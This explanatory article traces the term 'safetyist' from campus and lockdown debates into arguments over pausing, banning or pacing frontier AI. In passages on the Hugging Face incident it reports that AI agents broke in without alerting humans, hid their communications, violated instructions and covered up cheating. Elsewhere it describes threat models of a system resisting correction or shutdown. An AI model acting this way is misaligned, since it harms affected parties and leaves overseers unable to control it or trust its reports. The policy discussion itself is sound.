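# The term "safetyist" and the debate over halting frontier AI development

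## The groups and policies in the dispute

"Safetyist" is a label for someone who prioritizes preventing harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers use it neutrally, others as a criticism. The term is used in a largely American dispute over whether companies building the most capable AI systems should continue at full speed, slow down or stop. The dispute reached national politics in September 2026. In an NPR article that month, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, Katie McQue connects this with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. She also points to a series of incidents involving AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves. In the worst incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing software, without alerting any human.

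### Frontier AI and existential risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A company trains such a model by running an enormous number of calculations over text and other data until the model responds well, rather than by writing out rules for how to answer a question or repair software. It then sells access to the model. The most capable models are soon replaced by newer ones. In March 2023, the frontier model was OpenAI's GPT-4. By July 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported on the US government's restrictions on frontier systems, the models at issue were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

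A model's capabilities become fully clear only after training, so anyone who wants to regulate training needs a measure that is available beforehand, usually the amount of computation. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank behind several public appeals about AI, says that most researchers accept computation as a good proxy for a model's power. A rule that applies above a stated number of calculations, counted as floating-point operations (FLOP), is called a compute threshold. Its advocates know that it is a crude tool. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) states a preference for limiting training by the capabilities of the finished system.

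An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The main fear about AI is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Many leading companies openly aim to build it. Those who fear it argue that nobody can yet guarantee that such a system's goals would match those of its makers, and that a system better than any human at planning and programming could prevent its makers from correcting any mismatch. They see the problem as urgent because AI may come to do the research that produces the next AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this loop is starting across the industry and that, left unchecked, it "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

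Nobody can calculate how likely the catastrophe is, and the published figures are personal guesses. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has long put the odds of AI "going bad" at roughly 10 to 20 percent, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes the experts as split between a 2 to 20 percent chance that AI destroys civilization and a chance above 90 percent. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern the technology, and objects to treating it as a roll of dice with fixed odds.

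People within the AI industry share the concern. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all endorsed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

### Where effective altruism comes in

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing most good. Concern about AI arose outside the movement, which did not initially focus on AI. Justen's account begins around 1995 with the Extropians, a mailing list of technological optimists where the teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky became a prominent voice. Yudkowsky then wanted superintelligence as fast as possible, but by 2001 he was trying to work out how to make it benevolent. He never found an answer that satisfied him, and he now wants AI development to stop. The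 readers of his blog grew into LessWrong, an online community for people interested in clear reasoning, which took human-level AI seriously well before the mainstream did. The same circle also helped start the AI race that it fears. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to the investor Peter Thiel, who gave them their first major funding.

Effective altruists first focused on extreme poverty, which is still a core concern, and looked for charities that could show results. Leading thinkers in the movement later gave more weight to people not yet born. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, so preventing it became a higher priority. By 2019, the movement's leading figures ranked rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the next century. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to the movement, recommended that its readers work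 on the problem.

Funders took longer to get involved. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), published a sharp critique of Yudkowsky's institute. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, made advanced AI an official area for grants. It has since put more than $530 million into the cause, according to a count by Justen, who works for a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds.

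Anthropic has personal and financial ties to EA. Seven senior OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leadership on safety, and many of its safety researchers come from circles that EA has influenced. Moskovitz was a major early investor. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei, joined the company in January 2025. Opponents emphasize these ties, and Africanews reports that some of them speak of a well-financed doomsday "cult". People within these circles disagree about Anthropic, however. Many people close to Yudkowsky consider it hypocritical for advancing the technology it warns about. Many around Open Philanthropy reply that only a company at the frontier can do the necessary research, set standards that competitors feel pressure to adopt, and warn of the dangers with authority.

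### The camps in autumn 2026

Several news organisations described the groups in the dispute in September 2026, and they classified people differently. Africanews puts Amodei among the doomers, an often pejorative label for people who think AI may well cause human extinction. The New York Times lists him with the executives who want to slow down, and NPR notes that people consider him an ally of effective altruism. The main groups are recognisable across these accounts, but the boundaries between them are loose.

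Accelerationists want faster AI development. Their best-known group, effective accelerationism or "e/acc", emerged on Twitter in late 2022. Its founding vision came from the anonymous account BasedBeffJezos, whose owner argued that the universe favours ever greater intelligence and that people should help it along. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen popularised a milder version, which emphasises what AI could do for medicine and living standards and the deaths that delay would cause. Justen says fewer people use the name now than in 2024 because the technology right has absorbed much of the movement's spirit. The technology right adds the nationalist argument that regulation would let China overtake the United States. Its best-known advocate in Washington is David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI. In July 2025 Sacks and his allies tried to penalise states that regulated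 AI, but the Senate rejected the measure by 99 votes to 1.

Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo, whom NPR calls safetyists, are among the people whose chief fear is human extinction. Hinton's research helped launch modern AI, and he has repeatedly warned about it in recent years. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity by the mid-2030s.

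Other critics focus on harm that AI already does. Timnit Gebru, a leading figure among them, co-led Google's Ethical AI team until she lost her post in 2020 in a dispute over a research paper. These critics object to facial recognition and hiring software that reproduces social bias, to mass surveillance, to the exploitation of workers and to the environmental damage done by data centres. Some regard talk of a future superintelligence as a distraction that lets companies avoid questions about their present products, which separates them from the extinction camp even though both groups distrust unregulated AI. The groups also differ in temperament. The typical safety advocate, Justen observes, likes technology and enjoys riding in driverless taxis, whereas many critics on the left despise AI products.

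The populist right has split from the technology right within Trump's coalition. Prominent populists include Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the Missouri senator Josh Hawley. *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, in The American Conservative, lists the populists' main fears as lost jobs, vast power in the hands of a tiny and unaccountable elite, and damage to families and children. Their proposals are sometimes vague, especially on jobs, but most would impose constraints and safeguards, such as limits on minors' access to chatbots or on the construction of data centres. In September 2026 Bannon joined the socialist senator Bernie Sanders at a Washington conference to demand restrictions on AI. Sanders asked for an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted slower development, a national regulator and China cut off completely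 from American AI technology.

Some serious participants fit none of these groups. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton think AI is transformative in the way electricity was, and reject both utopian and apocalyptic accounts of it. Justen leaves them off his list of tribes because nobody is spending millions or running conferences to build a community around the idea.

### Pause, ban and pacing

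A pause is a temporary halt to training more capable models, ending on a set date or once certain conditions are met. In the best-known proposal, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes a pause that would last until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control.

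A ban has no end date, and governments would lift it only if developers met a stated standard of safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. This resembles PauseAI's open-ended pause, but people who ask for a pause generally assume that training will resume. The two proposals also differ in scope, since PauseAI would halt training of any system more capable than a model from 2023, whereas the *Statement* concerns only systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A ban can therefore be narrower than a pause, but some proposed bans go further than the *Statement*. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds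 It, Everyone Dies*, also forbids activities that materially advance toward superintelligence, because nobody can be sure which further step would produce it.

Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities by agreement without stopping it. Amodei says it "does not mean halting model training". Companies would take adequate time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

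Suppose a company sells a chatbot, is halfway through training a more capable model, and plans a larger one for next year. Both new models would be above the pause's threshold.

| | Chatbot on sale | Model in training | Next year's larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | Stays on sale | Training stops, and can resume when the pause ends | Waits until the pause ends |
| **Ban** | Stays on sale, perhaps with limits on retraining | Stops if it falls under the ban; otherwise continues, perhaps under inspection | If it falls under the ban, the company may not build it until the standard of safety is reached |
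| **Pacing** | Stays on sale | Training continues while outside evaluators check the work | Goes ahead, probably later than the company planned |

As the first column shows, a halt need not mean switching off existing products. The Future of Life Institute stated in 2023 that its pause would not affect systems already on the market. Even the much stricter *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let people keep using existing models, partly because developers have published the weights of many models (the numbers that make up a trained model), and no government could recall them. The agreement would forbid retraining those models above a threshold of 10²³ calculations.

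The ban's effect on the half-trained model depends on how the ban is written. The *Statement* contains no rule for such a case. *Article IV* of the draft treaty from the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website would let an international agency monitor permitted training runs and order a pause in any that showed worrying capabilities or behaviour, so a ban may itself include pauses. Pacing leaves most to later negotiation, because companies and governments would have to agree on the length of the delay.

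### Worry without support for a halt

People can worry about AI risk without supporting a halt, though the label "safetyist" often does not distinguish the two positions. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm of misaligned agents could do catastrophic damage, but he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

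Staff at the leading companies hold the same range of views. In July 2026 more than 1,200 of them signed a letter that asked the US government to help develop the tools for slowing AI, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One signatory at OpenAI wrote that he did not favour stopping. Another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban in the near future. Zvi, who writes a newsletter on AI and fears AI may kill everyone, endorsed the letter. He says that until the Hugging Face break-in he would have opposed forcing the companies to slow down, because he thought the available tools were poor and it was too early.

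In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi presses Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. The same question can distinguish between other opponents of a halt. Those who answer yes object only because rivals would continue, so a verifiable treaty might change their minds. Others think that even a universal halt would do more harm than it prevented.

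People can support a halt without fearing extinction. Bannon talks mostly about jobs, children and the political power of technology companies. But Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that he and Hinton both signed the call for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025.

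## How "safetyism" passed from campus politics to AI

The word "safetyism" is older than the dispute over AI and began as a criticism of American universities. Greg Lukianoff, a free-speech lawyer, and Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, popularised it in *The Coddling of the American Mind* (September 2018), which grew out of their 2015 essay in The Atlantic. They credit the word to Pamela Paresky, the book's lead researcher and in-house editor, according to The American Mind's author page *Pamela Paresky*.

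### The campus meaning

In *The Safety Police*, a shorter article on the same theme, Haidt and Lukianoff define safetyism as a culture or belief system in which safety has become "a sacred value". People in such a culture will not trade off safety against other practical and moral concerns, however unlikely or trivial the danger. The term applies to a parent who refuses to weigh the chance of a broken arm against the pleasure of climbing trees, but not to one who weighs them and still forbids climbing.

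Haidt and Lukianoff also claim that overprotection harms the people it is supposed to protect. They argue that when adults shield children from every imaginable danger and teach them to stay "emotionally safe", the children grow up more fragile. Adults take this fragility as a sign that the children need more protection, which makes them more fragile still. Haidt and Lukianoff compare this with the effort to keep children away from peanuts, which they say became a main cause of the allergies it was meant to prevent.

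On campus, critics of "safetyism" objected to trigger warnings and "safe spaces", rooms where students could avoid people who disagreed with them. In Times Higher Education's *The fragile generation and the coddling of young minds*, Haidt applies the word "safetyism" to the reaction against an article by the philosopher Rebecca Tuvel. An open letter demanded that the journal retract the article, and one critic wrote on Facebook that it "enacts violence". Haidt thinks this reaction makes sense only to people who believe that hurtful words are acts of violence and deserve punishment.

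The evidence for the feedback loop is limited. Celniker (2021) found that college students who reported distorted habits of thought, such as assuming the worst, were more likely to hold safetyist beliefs. This is a correlation, so it cannot show that protection made anyone fragile. Celniker also says the theory is about *minor* stressors, and points to doubts about the research on whether hardship makes people more resilient. Other critics rejected the whole diagnosis. Moira Weigel, reviewing the book for The Guardian, thought its authors enjoyed lives free of discrimination and therefore dismissed real crises as existing only in students' heads.

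### From campuses to lockdowns

The word soon spread to wider arguments about American society. The Christian Science Monitor's *How safety first ethos is destabilizing US society* (2019) reports Haidt and Lukianoff's worry that people who treat safety as sacred never feel safe enough. Opponents of an AI ban similarly worry that it might never end if developers must first prove their systems safe.

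In 2020 critics of the Covid-19 lockdowns began using the word. An essay in UnHerd about closed beaches contrasted safetyism with the spirit of play, in which friends dare one another to new feats of risk and skill. In *Safetyism Isn't the Problem*, written for The New York Times during the debate over reopening, Paresky wrote that both sides were arguing against caricatures of each other. She pointed out that everyone tolerates some risk, including supporters of lockdowns. But she did see safetyism in officials who could not change course, closing beaches and requiring masks outdoors even as evidence grew that the virus rarely spread there.

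The pandemic changed what critics meant by "safetyism". They objected to lockdowns mainly because people had to give up schooling, work and company for the sake of safety. Few objected mainly because lockdowns left citizens less resilient to viruses. The main charge became the refusal to make trade-offs, and the claim about fragility largely disappeared. Critics of AI safety mostly use the word in this later sense.

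### "Against Safetyism", April 2023

*Against Safetyism* (Hobart and Huber, 2023) brought the word into the AI debate on 17 April 2023, weeks after the open letter in support of a six-month pause. The essay appeared in Pirate Wires, an online publication about technology and politics. Byrne Hobart writes a newsletter on finance and technology, and Tobias Huber is a writer and technology founder.

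As RealClearBooks' excerpt from *Against Safetyism* shows, they start from the alarm that followed the release of ChatGPT. Elon Musk had once warned that with AI people were "summoning the demon", and some people saw chatbots as the forerunners of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across most mental work. Hobart and Huber then take up two thought experiments that they class among the most extreme speculations about doomsday. In "Roko's basilisk", a future superintelligence punishes people who knew that it might exist and did not help create it. In the "paperclip maximizer", an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything else, people included, into material for them. Hobart and Huber object that such scenarios rest on questionable assumptions, many of which treat AI as if it were human. They list four:

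- Nobody can build safety measures into these systems.
- Nobody can contain an AI.
- Natural selection will act on a future AGI as it acts on living things.
- A superintelligent AI will invariably turn evil.

Most people who fear superintelligence could reject all four as worded and keep their conclusion. They need to believe only that developers do not yet know how to make such a system safe, which is a weaker claim than that nobody ever could. They also do not need to assume that the system would be evil, since the paperclip maximizer example is meant to show that indifference would be enough. Nor do they need to appeal to natural selection, since a system might resist being switched off simply so that it could finish its task.

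Containment is the most important of the four, since people who could reliably confine an AI would have much less reason to halt its development. Later events have weakened Hobart and Huber's case on this point. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical Breakthrough Journal essay whose title uses the slang for a person's estimate of the odds of catastrophe, reports that during the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI's agents communicated in secret through message boards, violated their instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up their cheating. A leading company failed to contain systems far short of superintelligence, though this does not show that containment is impossible.

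Pirate Wires' editor, Mike Solana, introduced the essay with a note that was more sympathetic to people worried about AI than the essay's title suggests. He wrote that he was not a blind accelerationist and that concern about AI was generally justified. But he had no patience for complaints about racist computers or talk of firebombing data centres, and he suggested that safetyism might be more dangerous than the field's most serious existential concerns.

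Hobart and Huber made a similar claim in their book *Boom* (2024). They write that "AI safetyism" has become dominant in Silicon Valley, and that the obsession with alignment, the effort to make an AI's goals match people's, could inhibit progress so much that it becomes "an existential risk in itself". They compare it with opposition to nuclear energy and fracking. The economics blog Cafe Hayek reproduces the passage in its *Quotation of the Day* (2025).

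Slower progress is an existential risk in the usual sense only if it does permanent and drastic damage. A long ban might do that, for instance if only advanced AI could have stopped some other catastrophe. A six-month pause seems much less likely to do so.

Nobody has established who first applied "safetyism" to AI, and someone may have done so before April 2023. It is also an inference that Hobart and Huber took the word from the campus and lockdown debates, though it had been widely used for several years by then.

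### "Beyond Safetyism", August 2025

*Beyond Safetyism*, published in *American Affairs* on 20 August 2025, applies the word to the politics of an entire presidency. The writer, a conservative who wants to regulate AI, tries to explain why so many other conservatives do not. Weeks earlier, some Republicans had tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years.

Many of Trump's supporters thought the left's worst failing during the pandemic had been fear, and that Democrats had told people to hide at home and wear masks because of a disease that was less deadly than advertised. They saw President Biden's executive order on AI as another fearful attempt to overregulate, this time aimed at a new technology. Warnings about extinction lost credibility because many Americans believed, "fairly or not", that they had already lived through one false alarm.

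The writer argues that the warnings fail as politics, but does not call them wrong and observes that experts are deeply divided. Voters rarely act on abstract threats unlike anything in their own lives, the writer says, and shrill warnings tend to make them shrug and accept deregulation. Conservatives should therefore start with harms people can already see: students let chatbots do their homework, chatbots invent facts, lonely users become dependent on them, and nobody knows whom to hold responsible when a chatbot talks someone into suicide.

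The writer attributes most of these harms to the way companies present AI rather than to its underlying capabilities. A superintelligent system could answer through a bare text screen, but companies make their products warm and flattering because that keeps people using them. The writer proposes that minors be allowed to use chatbots only with the consent and supervision of a parent or teacher, with the restriction lifted as companies show that they have designed products suitable for children. OpenAI already said that users aged 13 to 18 needed a parent's consent, but its sign-up process took about twenty seconds and had no way of checking.

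Accelerationists reply that any regulation helps China. The writer answers that even during the nuclear arms race, the United States tested its bombs on remote Pacific atolls rather than over Kansas, and did not let every entrepreneur with investors open a weapons laboratory. Keeping chatbots away from children would also not affect industrial or medical AI. The writer admits the proposal would do nothing about rogue AI, biological weapons, cyberattacks or lost jobs.

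The original complaint was that adults shielded young people too much, yet here an opponent of safetyism wants to shield them from chatbots, citing Haidt's own research on the harm that smartphones do to teenagers. The two positions are consistent if some dangers, such as falling out of a tree, strengthen a child and others, such as a flattering chatbot, do not. But then people have to examine each danger separately, and calling a policy safetyist does not tell them which kind it guards against. A 2026 opinion piece in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution turned the word on conservatives, calling patriotic school curricula that play down slavery "safetyist", and added that people tend to apply the label to their opponents' concerns.

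### The same complaint in other words

Senior officials in the Trump administration have made similar complaints. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes Vice President JD Vance, who told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". It also quotes David Sacks on a "doomer industrial complex". A year later, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Vance had sought to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). None of these phrases includes the word "safetyism". They show that officials shared the complaint, but not that anyone in the White House got it from Pirate Wires or Haidt.

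The older campus complaint about the policing of opinion also reached AI. The Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* accuses Anthropic of using "safety" as a cover for progressive politics, because its model resists requests to challenge accepted views on climate change or transgender rights. This complaint is about what chatbots will say, not whether a more capable system could escape human control, so someone could accept it in full and still want a halt to frontier development.

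### Whether the analogy holds

The theory in *The Coddling of the American Mind* depends on injuries being small enough to survive. A child who falls off a low branch can learn to climb more carefully, but extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten worries that people who fail to align an AI the first time "probably won't get a second chance".

Even after very bad technical surprises, people have usually been able to correct their mistakes. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed a disputed number of people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation, but the designers survived and could find and correct their mistake. The fear about superintelligence is that a comparable error would leave no one able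 to correct it.

The size of the possible loss also affects the charge that safetyists refuse to make trade-offs. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A precaution that costs *c* and removes a probability *p* of a loss *L* is worth taking when *p* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*L*. If the precaution costs 1, the probability must exceed 1 percent for a loss of 100, but only one in a million for a loss of a million. Weighing costs can therefore lead someone to take an unlikely catastrophe very seriously. Haidt and Lukianoff's definition of safetyism would fit someone who wanted to halt AI whatever the halt cost and however small the risk became.

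Price's rule can justify too much caution if people apply it to every disaster they can imagine. In Noahpinion's *My thoughts on AI safety*, the economics writer Noah Smith accepts that a very intelligent AI might conceivably kill everyone. But he adds that people can say something similar about synthetic biology and many other technologies, which reminds him of the mock advice "Never do anything for the first time." Applying the rule requires a probability, and people can only guess at the one for AI, so they can use the arithmetic to identify what they disagree about but not to resolve it.

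Much therefore depends on whether AI's failures will be small enough to survive. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, thinks they will be. On this view, AI is roughly a normal science like physics or biology, though perhaps more dangerous, and its risks should be managed in much the same way. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, also rejects treating AI as a separate species. The sceptics in Breakthrough Journal, drawing on careers spent studying environmental alarms, say that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit.

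If they are right, part of the analogy holds. People can study what the agents did at Hugging Face and build better defences, and a halt in 2023 would have prevented both the damage and the chance to learn from it. Those who expect a catastrophe answer that lessons from weak systems may not apply to a system that can outwit the people testing it. They might still find small accidents useful as warnings. If safety measures prevent every minor disaster, the public may see no reason to act until a system is too powerful to stop. But anyone who accepts that argument has a reason to ban AI after an early accident, and most critics of safetyism want the opposite.

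The critics' stronger reply is that a halt has victims too. *The Enemies of Progress*, published by From the New World, blames regulation for stagnation in nuclear power, drug discovery and high-speed transport. It claims that mRNA vaccines would also have stalled without Operation Warp Speed, the American government's programme to hurry them into use, and that hundreds of thousands more people would have died of Covid-19. The deaths of patients waiting for a treatment that AI could have found matter as much as deaths in an accident, but they are easier to overlook because nobody can identify the victims.

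This reply does not depend on the campus theory, because delay harms these patients without making them fragile. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) is closer to the original idea that protection causes the harm it is meant to prevent. It claims that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands.

A society that delays a medicine can still release it later and save everyone who falls ill from then on, whereas extinction is permanent. But if AI does speed up medicine, delaying AI will almost certainly lead to deaths, and to more of them with each year of delay, while experts dispute whether AI would cause extinction at all. A person could reasonably support a six-month pause but oppose a thirty-year ban.

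## Who is called a safetyist, by whom and why

"Safetyist" sometimes means a believer in safetyism, but many people who use it about AI mean only someone who works on AI safety or gives it priority. The two senses come from different ways of forming the word, and readers often have to judge from context which one a writer intends.

### Two ways to form the word

"Safetyist" can be a neutral description or an accusation, depending on whether it comes from "safety" or "safetyism". English speakers add "-ist" to a subject to name someone who works on it, as in "ethicist", so a safetyist could be someone who works on safety or prioritizes it. They also replace "-ism" with "-ist" to name someone who holds a doctrine, as in "socialist". In that sense, calling someone a safetyist accuses them of safetyism, which Haidt and Lukianoff defined as a refusal to trade safety off against anything else.

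The words "safetyist" and "safetyism" both appear outside the AI debate. *ism or ist does it matter*, an article on a workplace safety website, points out that a person can belong to a movement without accepting its whole ideology, so someone could be a safetyist "without being into safetyism". Wooden, in *A Call To Rhetorical Arms Against Safetyists*, wants to make "safetyist" "a dirty word", and complains that other -isms have matching nouns that people dread, while safetyism has none. After searching Google Trends, Google's Ngram Viewer (which charts how often words appear in books) and a large corpus of American English, Wooden concluded that "safetyism" had entered the language but "safetyist" had not.

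Dictionaries also mix the two senses. WordToolSet's *Safetyist*, which draws on the volunteer-written dictionary Wiktionary, marks the noun as rare and defines it as a proponent of safetyism or someone obsessed with safety. Wiktionary's *safetyism* defines that word as an obsession with keeping people safe from perceived threats. Yet WordToolSet derives "safetyist" from "safety" plus "-ist", and its one example fits the neutral sense better. The speaker recalls a conversation with "another safetyist", which suggests the speaker is one too. The speaker could be joking about an obsession, but is more likely naming a shared concern.

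### The word as a description

The clearest example of the neutral sense is *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (27 June 2024), an essay in which the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström repeatedly pairs "AI safetyists" with "AI ethicists". The ethicists, Gebru among them, work on harms from present technology, while the safetyists worry about an AI that could rival humanity for control of the world. Häggström says his own intellectual contributions are mostly on the safety side, so he is using the term for his colleagues. He ends by calling on the two groups to unite.

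Häggström needs the noun "safetyist" because he describes three camps, ethicists, safetyists and accelerationists, and the accelerationists already had a name. At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, an accelerationist in Häggström's scheme, argued alongside the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell that AI does not pose an existential risk. Häggström calls their opponents, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, AI safetyists. He would rather see ethicists and safetyists allied against the accelerationists, since both want caution. Émile Torres, a critic of all the futurist movements around AI, groups safetyists with accelerationists because both descend from those movements. Torres expects the safetyists to rejoin the race to superintelligence as soon as they believe they have solved alignment.

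A safetyist in Häggström's sense does not necessarily want to halt AI development. He recalls that until around 2022, talk of slowing AI was "more or less taboo" among safetyists because they feared sounding like Luddites. Before then, they would typically have worked on making advanced AI safe while others built it.

Häggström had expected ethicists and safetyists to accuse each other equally of stealing attention, but he found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethicists. Their complaint assumes that the two fields divide a fixed amount of attention and money. But alarm about extinction could also draw more people to AI's social effects. Häggström cites Grunewald, who found that AI ethics appeared to gain attention and resources during 2023, after two open letters about extreme risks. He also cites an experiment in which Friedrich found that people who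 had first encountered AI safety concerns gave more support to work on AI ethics. Häggström admits that neither result is conclusive, and many other things happened in AI in 2023.

Effective altruists also use the word for their own side. One of them, writing on the movement's online forum when AI agents were still mostly a prospect, hoped that AI ethicists and safetyists would form a united front. The writer thought safetyists had begun to take seriously social problems they used to play down. The writer preferred a pause to other policies but worried that the movement had become too focused on it and might neglect smaller gains.

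Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, treats safetyists as one party to a negotiation. In autumn 2025 he urged them to make a deal with the technology right in which federal law would override the states' AI laws and include safety rules for frontier models. He alternates between "safetyists", "safety advocates" and "the safety movement" without any change of tone. He wants AI to spread quickly through the American economy and doubts that slowing its deployment would make it safer, so he is not simply speaking for the safetyists.

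Leicht also tries to explain why David Sacks kept attacking effective altruists and safety advocates, who are perhaps "the least left-aligned, most pro-technology camp" among the technology right's opponents. He argues that Sacks can attack them without losing support in his party, because the Republican Party contains no effective altruists and no "AI safety senators". If Sacks dismissed worries about jobs or children's mental health in the same way, powerful Republicans would turn against him. This is a guess about motive, and Leicht also mentions old quarrels within Silicon Valley and the safety movement's political mistakes. But it would explain why safety advocates who like technology get more abuse from technologists than critics who dislike it.

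The word had reached general readers by 26 September 2026, when NPR used it for Hinton and Kokotajlo in its guide to the factions, but it had not become standard. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, published the same month, used "doomers" and "accelerationists", both in quotation marks, and said the argument was no longer simply between those two groups.

### The word as an accusation

An early hostile use of the term comes from the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. On Friday 17 November the company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave only a vague explanation. By Monday about 700 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter demanding that the board resign. Many observers suspected the directors thought Altman was moving too fast.

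*Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI* (2023), written that Monday, blamed a class of "policy-obsessed, panic-oriented, and fantasy-prone" people, known variously as "safetyists", "decels", "doomers" or "effective altruists". The essay conceded that these groups did not overlap completely and that nobody yet knew what had alarmed the board, but it still accused them of grandiosity, poor judgment and a habit of seeking private advantage through government. It then described the pandemic's lockdowns and school closures as "safetyism", so it almost certainly used "safetyist" in the same sense.

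A note beneath the essay is harder to classify. It refers to a paper by Helen Toner, one of the directors, that praised Anthropic's "more conservative safetyist approach". Here "safetyist" might mean only that Anthropic was more cautious than OpenAI. The phrase sounds like a sneer mainly because of the essay above it, and would seem neutral in Häggström's essay.

Nobody has established who first called people worried about AI "safetyists". The essay on OpenAI presents the word as already current in November 2023, so someone had probably used it earlier. There is no documented use of it about AI before 2023, but slang can circulate in conversation and on social media long before it appears in an essay.

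Another hostile example, probably also from 2023, is a reader's comment on a post in the newsletter Roots of Progress. The post argued that people who favour technological progress should acknowledge AI's risks and look for solutions. The reader suspected that any such solution would end in government control, and wrote that "all the AI safetyists believe in a centralized approach". As proof, the reader claimed that Yudkowsky had suggested using nuclear weapons against countries that refused to stop rogue developers. Yudkowsky had in fact proposed, in Time magazine, that governments should be willing to bomb data centres that defied a global ban. His actual view would not show what all safetyists believe either, since many of them do technical research and have no plan for world government.

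The newsletter's author replied, "I don't consider myself to be on the 'safetyist' side!", and rejected the choice between safetyism and its opposite. The author used nuclear power as an example, crediting engineers with building containment structures that helped prevent casualties in the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. In the author's view, regulators then did harm by adopting an approval process that gave them no incentive to weigh costs against benefits. The author wanted AI to have similar safety engineering without such an approval process. Someone who wants effective safety engineering for AI could count as a safetyist in Häggström's sense, but this author associated the word with "safetyism" and rejected the label.

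Dean W. Ball, a former senior adviser on AI in the Trump White House, writes of "the tautological pattern of the AI safetyist mind" in his 2026 essay *2023*. He imagines a safetyist who answers every doubt about what a superintelligence could do by repeating that it is superintelligent, and who then insists on banning it. Ball objects that intelligence alone cannot replace experiments, money and hidden knowledge, so even a very intelligent system might be too weak to take over the world.

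The passage is hostile, but Ball accuses safetyists of reasoning in a circle, not of "safetyism" in the sense of caring too much about safety. He says he would support a ban if he thought an AI could master molecular engineering overnight. He also distances himself from the "anti-doom" crowd, because he thinks people may misuse AI in catastrophic ways. Ball first proposed the bargain that Leicht recommended in 2025, so he was willing to negotiate with the people whose reasoning he mocked.

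On LessWrong, *What if superintelligence is just weak* attacked Ball's argument, and a reader asked its author to treat Ball with more respect. The author answered by quoting the "safetyist mind" passage as evidence that Ball mocked people too. The reader still thought Ball argued in good faith. The imagined speech probably offended the author more than the word "safetyist" did, since the passage would be just as mocking if Ball had written "the mind of the AI safety researcher".

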